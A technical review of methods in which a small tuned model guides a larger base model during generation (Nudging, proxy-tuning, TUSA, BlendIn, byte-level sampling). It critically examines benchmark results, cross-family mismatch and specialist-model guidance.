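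Nudging is clearly faster than proxy-tuning, taking 286 seconds on 100 arithmetic problems against 5,330. Both ran through a programming interface that processed the whole text again at every call, which slows any method that makes a call for each token. A more efficient version of Nudging ran Llama-2-70b at 87% of its unguided speed.

#### Why a few words are enough

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, help explain why so few words have such a large effect. They measure a model's *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Tuning reduces this number by a factor of two to five overall, and can cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. When they used the tuned Llama-3-8B to nudge the untuned 70B model, a short opening in the tuned style made the large model's branching factor fall quickly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026),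 which reports the same experiment, notes that most of the nudging happened early in the answer.

After a familiar opening, the base model becomes confident and rarely needs the guide again. But it can become just as confident after a bad opening, and then the guide won't correct it.

### Where Nudging fails

The pair that Yang and colleagues used became more certain but was no more accurate than the guide. In tests by Fei and colleagues, Llama-3-70b guided by the tuned 8B model did worse than the 8B model alone on many benchmarks. It scored lower on the GSM problems, on two easier arithmetic sets (70.3% against 78.0%, and 77.2% against 78.9%), and, by a small margin, on questions about common sense and dates.

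Fei and colleagues' explanation is that Meta's post-training taught the small model skills the large one lacks. As support, they cite Meta's own results on MATH, a set of competition problems. The tuned 8B model solved 51.9% without examples, while the untuned 70B model solved 41.4% with them. In this pair, the large model is worse at math but writes most of the answer. The threshold doesn't account for this, because it depends only on the base model's confidence and not on which model is more likely to be right. Raising the threshold would let the small model write more, but as it approaches 1, the result becomes the small model's own answer.

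This pair's apparent success on the last-letter puzzle is also doubtful. The pair scored 42.0% and the guide alone 21.3%, but the tuned Llama 3 models write the letters in capitals, which the grading counted as wrong. The directly tuned 70B model scored 2.7% under that rule and 94% when Fei and colleagues ignored capitals, so the pair's lead over the guide may be due almost entirely to its use of lower case.

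#### The sentence of words beginning with Y

A reasonable word from the guide can ruin an answer. For example, when asked for a sentence of praise in words beginning with Y, the guided Gemma-2-27b replied with the first line of its prompt. Fei and colleagues show the final answers and describe the failure as follows.

The base model is unsure how to begin, so the guide supplies a word such as "You". This is a sensible choice because it begins with Y and both models use it when they answer alone. But the first line of the prompt also begins with "You", and the base model continues with the rest of that line, "are a helpful assistant". It is probably copying, which untuned models do readily and usually with high confidence. If so, its probabilities stay above the threshold and the guide cannot intervene until the sentence is complete.

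With Llama-2, the guide wrote a polite introduction, but the sentence of praise that followed was the same line from the prompt. OLMo failed in the opposite way. Its base model was unsure at every token, so the guide wrote the whole answer, "Yay! You've completed you're task with delight", just as it did by itself.

The task is hard even for directly tuned models, and none of the three followed the rule completely. The tuned Gemma model came closest, with "You're yearningly youthful, yet yearningly wise." The untuned Gemma model at least attempted to use words starting with Y, but it stopped doing so when guided.

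Fei and colleagues say their method assumes a well-calibrated base model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often it is right. They suggest that information from the guide could help decide when to intervene.

### When the guide is unsure too

The base model's uncertainty indicates where it may need help, but not whether the guide can provide it. Nudging works well at the start of an answer, where an untuned model may spread its probability over dozens of openings while a tuned guide is almost certain of one. At a difficult step in a proof, both models may be unsure. Nudging then still replaces the large model's choice with the small model's, even if the guide gives its chosen word a probability of only 0.1. Gan and colleagues argue that guides often struggle at the same positions as the base model.

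Zhu and colleagues examine the guide's uncertainty directly. Their guide comes from MARA, the method in *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It is a network of only about 4 million parameters that cannot write text. At each step, the base model ranks its candidate tokens, and the guide accepts or rejects the top one based on the base model's internal state. If the guide rejects that token, it moves to the next, and if it rejects them all, the last one goes into the answer. In one test, over 95% of the accepted tokens came from the base model's top three.

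The entropy of a choice between two options is greatest when each has a probability of one half, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. Zhu and colleagues found that the guide's entropy was often close to this maximum, on both general and safety prompts and throughout the answer. At those points the guide rated acceptance and rejection as almost equally likely, but constant guidance turns even a 51% probability of rejection into a definite rejection.

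The guide's decisions may still be useful despite their high entropy. MARA's training includes a bonus for high entropy, so its probabilities may understate how often it is right. Constant guidance from MARA also improved the overall preference score in all 21 original comparisons, across seven models and three sets of safety prompts, which random decisions would not have done.

#### The TUSA rule

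Zhu and colleagues propose *TUSA*, which applies the guide's decision only when a score is high enough:

$$R=(\ln 2-H)\times S$$

$H$ is the entropy of the guide's adjusted probabilities, so the bracket is zero when the guide is evenly split, 0.020 when it is split 60 to 40, and 0.368 when it is split 90 to 10. $S$ measures how rare the candidate token is in a large collection of documents, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is meant to keep the guide from intervening on common words such as "the" and "of".

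The moving threshold is the average score of the last ten tokens multiplied by a constant, which Zhu and colleagues set between about 0.4 and 1.5, depending on the model and the benchmark. If the recent average is 0.02 and the constant is 0.5, the threshold is 0.01. When the guide is split 60 to 40 on a rare word with $S=0.8$, the score is 0.016 and the guide's decision counts. If the split is the same on a common word with $S=0.05$, the score is 0.001 and the base model's token is kept. So a slight preference is enough if the word is rare and the guide has recently been even less decided.

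Important words can also be common. "Not" and "never" can each reverse the meaning of a sentence, but they have low rarity scores. Zhu and colleagues reply that a sufficiently confident guide can make up for a low $S$.

#### What TUSA gains and loses

TUSA skips about half of the interventions. At its best settings, it applied guidance to between 27% and 67% of tokens. On three sets of safety prompts, its combined preference score beat constant guidance from MARA in 14 of 15 comparisons, by up to 15.6 points. Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness show a different pattern. Each cell gives the change in helpfulness and then in harmlessness, relative to constant guidance, in percentage points of wins minus losses:

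| Base model | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | +36.2, −5.5 | +28.3, −11.6 | +17.2, −7.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | +13.6, +4.5 | +28.9, −19.6 | +11.9, −6.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | +6.0, −1.5 | +7.1, −10.1 | +9.0, −5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.0, +3.5 | −2.0, +12.6 | +3.5, +11.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0, +4.0 | +8.0, −0.6 | +0.4, +1.6 |

On the Mistral models, helpfulness rose in all nine comparisons and harmlessness fell in eight of them. The combined score doesn't show this because an answer wins only if it is better on both measures and loses only if it is worse on both, so any trade-off counts as a tie. For Mistral-7B-v0.2 on BeaverTails, 415 of the 700 comparisons were ties. The separate counts for each measure imply that TUSA's answer was more helpful but more harmful in 292 of these ties, and less helpful but less harmful in 122.

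The original tests of MARA may explain this. With the reward settings that worked best overall on Mistral, Zhang and colleagues found that constant guidance made answers less harmful than the unguided model's in all nine comparisons, but less helpful in eight. Relative to constant guidance, TUSA has almost the opposite effect. Skipping half of the interventions seems to undo part of both the reduction in harm and the loss of helpfulness. TUSA still keeps much of the benefit, making Mistral's answers less harmful than the unguided model's in seven of the nine comparisons and leaving them unchanged in one.

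Using less guidance does not fully explain the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmlessness rose on all three sets of prompts, and helpfulness rose on two. TUSA also beat a version that guided the same share of tokens, chosen at random, by an average of 6.0 to 12.2 points depending on the set. That comparison uses only the combined score, so it does not show whether TUSA's choice of tokens protects harmlessness.

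The guide's confidence may also contribute less than the word-rarity score. Zhu and colleagues found a gain over constant guidance of 0 to 4.5 points when they used confidence alone, and 4.5 to 11.0 points when they used both. This weakens the case that the guide's uncertainty is the main problem, because ignoring common words seems to account for much of the improvement.

The scores come from the same Beaver reward and cost models that Zhang and colleagues used to train the guide, so they could favour some kinds of answer. A GPT-4 evaluation of one comparison, Mistral-7B-v0.1 on SafeRLHF, also showed a gain in helpfulness (25.8 points) and a small loss in harmlessness (2.0 points). The base models had already been through instruction tuning, so the experiments test adjusting a finished assistant, not turning an untuned model into one. TUSA also saves little time, because the small guide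 still has to run at every token to measure its confidence, and the base model takes about 94% of the running time anyway.

TUSA doesn't use the base model's uncertainty, just as Nudging doesn't use the guide's. TUSA's guide can therefore override the base model's confident mistakes, which never trigger Nudging, but it can also override confident correct answers. BlendIn, by Gan and colleagues, uses both models' uncertainty, because its average gives the guide more weight when the guide is more confident relative to the base model.

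## What mismatch between model families consists of

Guidance would be most useful if it worked across model families, because users could then steer a new base model as soon as it was released, using a small tuned model they already had. The fourth premise, that the models' vocabularies and writing habits match, is least likely to hold when the models come from different families.

Mismatch covers three problems. First, the models may split text into different tokens, so their probabilities refer to different things. Second, they may format and word their output differently, or use different prompt templates. Third, the guide may have to continue text that it would never have written, which can make its predictions worse. A shared tokenizer removes only the first problem. Even models from the same family can have either of the other two.

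### Different vocabularies

Proxy-tuning needs a shared vocabulary because it adds the models' logits token by token. Suppose the base model has a single token for "Sofia", while the guide splits it into "So" and "fia". The guide has no logit for "Sofia", and its logit for "So" also covers every other word it starts with that token.

Using only the tokens that both models have does not fully solve this, because a model's predictions also depend on where a word is split. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OLMo-2-1B, which has one token for " world". After "Hello", the model gives that token a probability of 0.03. If the text ends in "Hello wor", the probability of "ld" is only 0.0005, because the training data never split the word there.

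Combining two models can create such cuts. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the combined probabilities favour "So", but one of the models has a single token for "Sofia". That model has to predict from a fragment it never saw in training, and it produces a garbage character. The error then repeats.

Yun and colleagues averaged the predictions of two tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B, at every token. The models scored 72.4% and 74.8% on MATH500 alone but only 59.6% together. Averaging only where the two models' token boundaries lined up, and where it would change the token, raised the score to 77.4%. A method that averages only when the main model's top probability is below 0.5 scored 74.2% without checking boundaries. Models are usually confident in the middle of a word, so this rule probably avoids most averaging at mismatched boundaries.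 Nudging uses a similar rule and should get some of the same protection.

Differences in tokenization do not explain all of the damage. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B split more than 99% of common English words identically, but averaging their predictions at every token still lowered the score on the GSM8K arithmetic problems from the 85.9% Qwen2 achieved alone to 80.0%. Averaging did help on MATH500.

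#### Sampling one byte at a time

Hayase and colleagues remove the need for a shared vocabulary by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. Computers store text as bytes, with one byte for each English letter. The method finds every valid tokenization of text that begins with the bytes written so far, groups these tokenizations by the next byte, and adds up the model's probabilities in each group.

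As an example with invented numbers, suppose the text ends in "So" and the model's possible tokens there are "Sofia" (0.06), "Some" (0.03) and "Soon" (0.01). Dividing each probability by their sum gives the next byte a 0.6 probability of being "f", 0.3 of "m" and 0.1 of "o". A model that writes "So" and "fia" as separate tokens calculates its probability for "f" differently. Both models then have probabilities for the same 256 bytes, so proxy-tuning can add and subtract them as usual.

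Only the last few bytes of a text are ambiguous, so the number of tokenizations to check stays small. But each model has to run about once per byte, and an English token averages about 4.5 characters, so generating a whole answer takes several times as much computation as generating it token by token.

Hayase and colleagues used this method to steer Llama-3.1-8B with a pair from another family, the tuned and untuned versions of OLMo-2-1B. The scores, in percent, were:

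| Test | Llama-3.1-8B alone | OLMo-2-1B guide alone | Guided Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The arithmetic result is the most impressive. All three models had five worked examples in the prompt, so the base model already had the format, and the combination still beat both the base model and the guide by more than 20 points. The MMLU gain is harder to interpret. Each question has four options, so the base model's 27.8% is close to guessing, and part of the improvement may come from giving a usable answer at all. On the open-ended requests of AlpacaEval, the combination did no better than the 1B guide alone. Hayase and colleagues did not test a directly tuned Llama-3.1-8B or a guide from the Llama family, so we don't know how much of the gap between the base model and a tuned one the method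 closed, or whether using a guide from another family hurt performance.

Still, the result suggests that a tuning difference can transfer to a model from another family. This may be because the two OLMo models share their family's tendencies, and subtracting one from the other cancels many of them. Nudging has no such subtraction and puts the guide's words into the answer unchanged.

Some ways of handling different vocabularies take less work. Nudging exchanges whole words between models, and methods that search over passages can have each model score the same text with its own tokenizer. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies (2025)* still combines predictions at each step, but it requires the models' outputs to match as text and lets any model whose output is shorter catch up.

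### Different habits of writing

Even with the same vocabulary, two models may write quite differently. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models (2025)* reports that a classifier can identify with high accuracy which model wrote an answer. Models differ in the phrases they use most and in how they use headings, bold type and lists. Answers to the same prompt scored 0.660 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap when they came from one model and 0.499 when they came from two.

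Differences in formatting habits could affect token substitution in two ways. If the guide opens with a heading and the base model rarely uses headings, the base model's next-token predictions may be uncertain, which triggers more guidance. Or the base model may continue in that format with high confidence, whether or not the format suits the question.

Differences in prompt templates can cause more serious trouble. Developers train tuned models with special markers that show, for example, where the user's message ends or where the model's private reasoning begins. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes (2026)* describes a small model that was learning from a larger one's predictions, including those for these markers. The small model tended to switch to a different token and eventually produced unreadable text. Putting the reasoning marker into the prompt, so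 that neither model had to predict it, avoided the problem. A similar conflict could arise during generation if the guide assigns high probability to a marker where the base model does not.

A model may also reply to text it is supposed to continue. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a system in which a very small model writes the opening words of an answer and a large one finishes it. By default, the large model tends to treat the opening as a complete message and reply to it, sometimes restating or contradicting it. The system therefore has to instruct the large model to continue from the middle of the sentence.

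Such habits can help as well as harm. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write all but the last turn of a conversation and another write the last, using all 72 ordered pairs of nine models. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch significantly changed the result for 18 pairs, when about four would be expected by chance. GPT-5-nano scored 13 points higher after turns written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored nearly 8 points lower after turns written by GPT-5-nano.

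Khraishi and colleagues attribute many of these changes to format, because the second model tends to keep the layout it inherits. This helps if the first model followed the instructions well. The effect also occurred between models from the same developer. Switches among three GPT-5 models changed their scores by at most 1.3 points on questions about a passage, but on the instruction test GPT-5-nano gained more than 10 points when it followed turns written by GPT-5.2. The models switched between whole turns, so these results are only a rough guide to what happens when models alternate within a sentence.

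The point at which a model ends its answer seems to depend more on its family. In their work on specialised models, Gan and colleagues found that same-family guides overrode the stop token in at most 24% of answers, while guides from other families did so in anywhere from 0 to 99%.

### Continuing another model's text

The best evidence on this problem comes from *on-policy distillation*, a training method in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model predicts each token from the ones before it. Like a guide, the teacher has to predict tokens in text that another model wrote, though the teacher is usually the larger of the two models and a guide is the smaller.

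*O²PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two models from the same family. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B solved 85.8% of the problems alone and Qwen3-1.7B solved 73.8%. When the 4B model had to finish solutions that the 1.7B model had begun, its accuracy fell, and it fell further as the opening grew longer. Some decline is inevitable, because if the small model writes the entire solution, the score has to be 73.8%. When the roles were reversed, the 1.7B model did better as the opening from the 4B model grew longer.

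The quality of the borrowed text therefore matters as well as its unfamiliarity. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation (2026)* separates the two by comparing correct and incorrect student answers. The teacher became markedly less able to reach the correct result as it had to continue more of a wrong answer, and the two groups differed clearly. This is partly reassuring for guidance, because a small guide that continues good text from a large model may predict better than it would on its own.

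Unfamiliar text also seems to make the teacher's predictions less reliable. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that as the student's text gets longer, the teacher becomes less confident and distinguishes less sharply between good and bad next tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reliability falls in a similar way as the text gets longer.

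*Trajectory-Refined Distillation (2026)* describes two ways this happens. After a wrong step, the teacher's probabilities split between continuing the mistake and starting to correct it. Under token substitution, a small difference in those probabilities could then decide whether the guide corrects the base model or helps it go wrong. When the student is stuck repeating itself, the teacher predicts more repetition. In logit-offset guidance, the tuned and untuned small models would probably both do this, so the difference between their predictions would be close to zero just when the base model needs help.

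A model's test scores are a poor indication of how well it recovers from an interruption. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 reasoning models with the beginning of a solution to a different problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 could reliably solve, the models reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the best ordinary mathematics scores, did so only 33.4% of the time, the second-worst result.

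### Nudging across families

Fei and colleagues tested Nudging across families with one base model, Gemma-2-27b, and two older guides. The table also includes their results for a guide from the Gemma family. All scores are percentages.

| Guide | GSM8K, guide alone | GSM8K, guided | MMLU, guide alone | MMLU, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
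| OLMo-7b-it | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |

Without a guide, the base model scored 6.7% on GSM8K and 17.7% on MMLU. With Llama-2-7b-chat as its guide, it scored 65.3% and 67.0%, while Llama-2-70b-chat, the largest tuned model in the guide's family, scored 48.5% and 57.4%. This case matters most in practice because an older guide made a newer base model score higher than any model in the guide's family.

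On MMLU, the Llama and Gemma guides each closed 86% of the gap to the directly tuned Gemma model, so changing families made almost no difference. On arithmetic, the Llama guide closed 74% and the Gemma guide 86%. But the Gemma guide is also much better at arithmetic, and the three guided scores are in the same order as the guides' own scores, so the shortfall may come from weaker guides and have little to do with family. Fei and colleagues tested only these two benchmarks across families, so the results show that cross-family guidance can work well but not how often it does.

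### Nine pairs of models

Gan and colleagues tested Nudging on many more combinations before proposing BlendIn. They used nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Three small guides (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1b-it and Qwen3-1.7B) each steered three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B-Base), which gave three pairs within families and six across them. The six benchmarks covered arithmetic, general knowledge, science questions, truthfulness and two kinds of safety prompts.

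A guide from the same family as the base model did not always help. The Qwen guide made the Qwen base model worse on all six benchmarks and had mixed results with the other two base models. The Gemma guide, however, raised the Qwen base model's arithmetic score by 23 points. The Llama and Gemma guides did about as well with base models from other families as they did within their own.

For the other two base models, the scores on samples of 100 questions were as follows, in percent:

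| Guide and base model | GSM8K, unguided | Nudging | BlendIn | TruthfulQA, unguided | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama | 11 | 27 | 31 | 58 | 48 | 50 |
| Gemma, Llama | 11 | 59 | 60 | 58 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama, Llama | 11 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 51 | 51 |
| Qwen, Gemma | 32 | 54 | 56 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Llama, Gemma | 32 | 67 | 67 | 40 | 47 | 49 |
| Gemma, Gemma | 32 | 66 | 66 | 40 | 43 | 43 |

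The 58% on TruthfulQA is Llama-3.1-8B's unguided score. It was wrongly attributed earlier to Gemma-2-9b, which scored 40% both alone and with the Qwen guide.

Every guide improved both base models at arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, every guide made Llama worse, including the one from its own family, and none made Gemma worse. Llama's guided scores were all within a point of the guides' own scores, which suggests that the guides largely determined the content of the answers. In these results, the base model and the task predict failure better than whether the guide and base model share a family.

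The low arithmetic scores also depend on the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% of the problems here but 55.3% in the tests by Hayase and colleagues, who gave it five examples. The five examples helped this model more than the Qwen guide did and almost as much as the other two guides.

#### Does vocabulary explain the failures?

Gan and colleagues first suspected that the models' tokens did not match. For each pair, they generated 100 tokens under guidance and counted how often the guide's suggestion was among the base model's 50 most likely tokens. This overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on any benchmark (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.05). The result was the same in a stricter test that counted only the tokens that made up 90% of the base model's probability.

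This is weak evidence because, with only nine pairs, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant. For arithmetic, the measured correlation was −0.07, but the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.70 and 0.62. The test measures how much the models agree on the next token, not whether they share a vocabulary or split words in the same places.

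Two results give better reasons to doubt that vocabulary is the main cause. The Qwen guide failed with the Qwen base model even though both belong to the same family. And if Qwen3 splits English words much as Qwen2 does, the Qwen guide and the Llama base model also split nearly all common words in the same places. Yet that pair gained far less at arithmetic than the other two Llama pairs.

The Qwen guide's way of answering is a more likely cause, though nobody has shown this directly. Qwen3 models can write long private reasoning before they answer, and a guide that favors starting such reasoning would be a poor match for an untuned model. A Qwen3 guide was also by far the most harmful of the four that Gan and colleagues later tried with a mathematics model.

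Some of the failures could also come from how they ran Nudging rather than from the pair of models. As they describe it, their version inserts a single token where Fei and colleagues insert a whole word, so the base model may extend that token into a different word.

### Why more guidance went with worse results

Gan and colleagues found that pairs with higher intervention rates tended to score lower. The correlation was significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, but not on the other three benchmarks. They suggest that performance usually suffers when the guide supplies more than about 20% of the tokens.

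The proposed explanation is a chain of errors. The base model gets stuck at a difficult step, which the guide is likely to find difficult too. When the guide supplies a wrong token, the text goes wrong and the base model becomes unsure more often, so the guide intervenes again. In the paper's example, the guide writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which leads to a wrong answer with an intervention rate of 28%, compared with 12% when it gets the sign right.

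The correlation does not establish this. When a task is hard for a base model, the model will be uncertain more often and make more mistakes, even if the guide does no harm. Each benchmark has only nine points, and three of them come from the Qwen guide. Its four pairings with Llama and Gemma on arithmetic and TruthfulQA all had intervention rates above 22%, so the trend may largely reflect one unusual guide. The trend also has exceptions, such as Llama on TruthfulQA, which scored slightly higher with the Qwen guide than with the Gemma guide even though the Qwen guide intervened much more often (about 31% of the time against 19%).

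Two of their own experiments also count against a simple version of the explanation. In one, they stopped all guidance once the intervention rate passed 15%. If interventions mostly caused further errors, this should have helped the worst pairs. All four pairs they tested on arithmetic got worse:

| Guide and base model | Nudging | Nudging with the 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Llama | 27 | 25 |
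| Qwen, Gemma | 54 | 46 |
| Gemma, Llama | 59 | 55 |
| Llama, Gemma | 67 | 58 |

They conclude that the quality of the guidance matters, not its quantity, and that a high intervention rate is a symptom of bad guidance. The test supports this less clearly, because the cap may have removed the wrong interventions. The Llama guide intervened in only about 10% of Gemma's tokens on the full test, yet a 15% cap lowered that pair's score by nine points. The drop makes sense if the cap applied to the share of guided tokens in the answer so far. One guided token at the start is an intervention rate of 100%, so the cap would have shut off guidance in the opening words, where Nudging intervenes most.

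In the other experiment, they used BlendIn with the Qwen guide and the Llama base model, and varied the threshold below which the base model gets help. When they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, which allows more intervention, scores rose from 25% to 32% on arithmetic, from 42% to 44% on TruthfulQA, and from 50% to 55% on XSTest.

Chains of errors surely happen sometimes, since the distillation studies show that wrong text makes a correct ending less likely. But they are not inevitable, because Qwen3-1.7B, the guide with the worst record here, recovered from 98.4% of the interruptions in Li and Goyal's tests, more than any other model. However, it had up to 32,000 tokens to recover in those tests, and in guidance the untuned base model, which writes most of the answer, would also have to recover. Testing the explanation properly would require inserting right and wrong tokens at the same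 point in the same answer and counting the interventions that follow.

### Blending instead of replacing

BlendIn keeps Nudging's trigger, so the guide has no influence unless the base model's top probability is below 0.4. At those positions it averages the two models' probabilities and picks the most likely token:

$$P_{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,P_{\text{guide}}+(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{base}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{g}{g+b}+0.1\,P_{\text{base}}(t_g)$$

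$g$ and $b$ are the top probabilities of the guide and the base model, and $t_g$ is the guide's most probable token. The fraction gives more weight to the more confident model. The last term gives the guide slightly more weight if $t_g$ is also plausible under the base model, and $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1. Across families, the method blends only the tokens that both models have, which Gan and colleagues report are more than about half of the tokens on average.

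Suppose a sum needs a minus sign. The base model assigns a probability of 0.35 to minus and 0.10 to plus, while the guide assigns 0.25 to minus and 0.30 to plus. Nudging would output plus, the guide's first choice. In BlendIn, the guide's weight $\alpha$ is about 0.47, and the blend correctly ranks minus first, at 0.30 to 0.19 for plus. But if the guide is confidently wrong, assigning 0.20 to minus and 0.70 to plus, $\alpha$ rises to 0.68 and the blend ranks plus first, at 0.51 to 0.25 for minus.

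This limit is general because the base model's top probability is always below 0.4, so BlendIn must choose the guide's token whenever the guide gives it a probability above about 0.63 and both models have that token. BlendIn can therefore correct a guide that is uncertain, but not one that is confident. If the Qwen guide's problem is a strong bias rather than uncertainty, BlendIn will do little about it.

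The results fit this. On the samples of 100 questions, BlendIn improved on Nudging by at most five points. The paper's headline gain of 50% is a rise from 10 to 15 correct answers on XSTest, and a reported gain of 33% is a rise from 3 to 4. On the full test sets, for the three model pairs tested, arithmetic scores did not change. The largest gain was from 52% to 54% on XSTest, with a margin of error of about six points.

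Gan and colleagues tried a stricter filter, which accepted the guide's token only if it was among the base model's likely choices and the guide was the more confident model. This scored below Nudging in six of nine comparisons, including arithmetic with the Gemma pair, where it scored 41% and Nudging scored 66%. Zhu and colleagues had more success ignoring the guide when it was unsure, but their base models were already instruction-tuned and could manage without the guide. An untuned model may need the guide's help even when the guide is unsure.

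Some of the figures in the paper also contradict each other. Nudging scores 3% on the XSTest sample and 52% on the full set with the Qwen guide and the Llama base model, and 10% and 90% with the Llama guide and the Gemma base model. Random sampling cannot produce such differences. The second pair adds up to 100%, as it would if one test counted refusals and the other answers, but the first pair does not. On the XSTest sample, the Llama and Gemma guides score at least 94% alone, while the directly tuned large models score about 15%. At its default settings, BlendIn scores 12% on arithmetic in the table of threshold settings but 29% in the main results for the full set, so the comparison of thresholds above also needs some caution.

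The XSTest results are therefore unusable, and BlendIn has no demonstrated advantage over Nudging on the full test sets. The arithmetic and TruthfulQA results seem more reliable, since Nudging scores similarly on the samples and the full sets. They support the broader finding that the same guide can help one base model and harm another, and that choosing a guide from the same family does not prevent this. The intervention rate may be useful as a warning sign, because a user could measure it on a small sample, without knowing the correct answers, before running a full test. A rate above 20% would be a reason to try another guide, but a lower rate would not show that the pair works, since Llama got worse on TruthfulQA with the Gemma guide at a rate of 19%.

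## Guiding a specialised model with a general one

The fifth premise, that the guide knows enough about the subject, is most doubtful when the base model is a specialist in mathematics, code or medicine and the guide is a general assistant. Users have reason to try this combination because specialist training can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, and general models that still refuse them are easy to find.

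Specialist training data can make a model less safe even if it contains nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests after training on arithmetic, code or sentiment labels. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews similar findings, including an analysis in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting reduced safety the most. But in tests of medical models, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that specialist training made UltraMedical safer and Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe.

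In August 2026, Gan and colleagues studied three specialised models: Mathstral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model. They did not test the models these were made from, so we don't know how much safety each one lost. MedGemma may have lost very little, since it still refused 99% of unsafe medical requests.

### Where only the specialist knows the next token

Gan and colleagues call a position *domain-hard* if predicting the next token correctly takes specialist knowledge. Formally, if $t^*$ is the specialist's most likely next token, the position is domain-hard when

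$$p_{\text{guide}}(t^*)\ll p_{\text{base}}(t^*)$$

A mathematics model might give the correct next term of a derivation a probability of 0.90, while the general model guiding it gives that term 0.05. In that case, the general model's higher probability for another term is not evidence that the mathematics model is wrong.

However, the formula only measures disagreement and sets no threshold for how large it must be. If the specialist is about to comply with a dangerous request that the guide would refuse, the guide also gives the specialist's token a low probability. The formula therefore cannot always distinguish positions where guidance would do damage from those where it is most needed.

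Gan and colleagues also count the decision to stop as domain-hard, reasoning that knowing when a task is complete depends on knowing the subject. Their main evidence of harm comes from these positions.

### How a correct answer gets buried

Their example is an arithmetic problem whose answer is $18. As they explain it, the failure happens in five steps:

1. The specialist solves the problem and writes "$18".
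2. Its most likely next token is the stop token.
3. The guide would normally add something after the answer, so it gives the stop token a low probability. The combined probabilities favour another word.
4. The specialist now has the start of a new sentence and continues it, producing more text and more numbers.
5. The grading program reads the last number, which is no longer 18.

Gan and colleagues tested guiding a specialised model with a general one using BlendIn, which takes a weighted average of the two models' probabilities where the specialised model is unsure. Suppose the specialised model gives the stop token a probability of 0.35 and "Let" 0.05, while the general model gives them 0.02 and 0.60. The blend gives the stop token 0.14 and "Let" 0.40, so the answer continues.

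They tried four guides with Mathstral. Only Ministral-8B comes from the same family. All figures are percentages of the arithmetic problems:

| Guide | Stop token overridden | Last number correct | Right number present but not last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 79.0 | 11.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.1 | 76.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4 | 75.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 27.7 | 61.3 |

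As guides, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B overrode the stop token equally often, but accuracy fell by 3 points with Llama and 51 with Qwen. Accuracy therefore depends far more on what the model writes after the answer than on whether it continues. With the Llama guide, the extra text presumably repeated the answer or contained no new number, though Gan and colleagues do not report the text itself.

The cause of the overriding is also less certain than the five steps suggest. BlendIn consults the guide only when the specialist's top probability is below 0.4, so it should not override a confident decision to stop. Mathstral may often have been unsure whether to stop, or the guide's earlier words may have changed the text. The column of overridden stops counts outputs in which a stop token appears before the end, so it's also possible that the specialist wrote the token and a programming fault kept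 the program going.

Different stop tokens could also contribute, because BlendIn blends only tokens that both models have, and model families often use different stop tokens. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B overrode none of MedGemma's stops. Ministral-8B also overrode none, while the guide from MedGemma's own family did worse, overriding 18.5%.

#### How much is due to reading the last number

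Most of the drop with Qwen3-8B as the guide probably comes from the grading rule. The share of outputs that contain the right number anywhere (the sum of the table's last two columns) is 90.5% without guidance, 92.6% with the Llama guide and 89.0% with Qwen3-8B. By this measure, guidance hardly affected Mathstral's ability to reach the answer.

Gan and colleagues stress that 84.8% of the wrong outputs under Qwen3-8B's guidance contain the right answer. This is less conclusive than it sounds, because about 55% of Mathstral's wrong outputs without a guide do too. A number can appear in the working by coincidence, and a longer output has more chances to include it. The extra text might also contain a second attempt that reaches a different result, in which case the model has changed its answer and the grader is right to mark it wrong.

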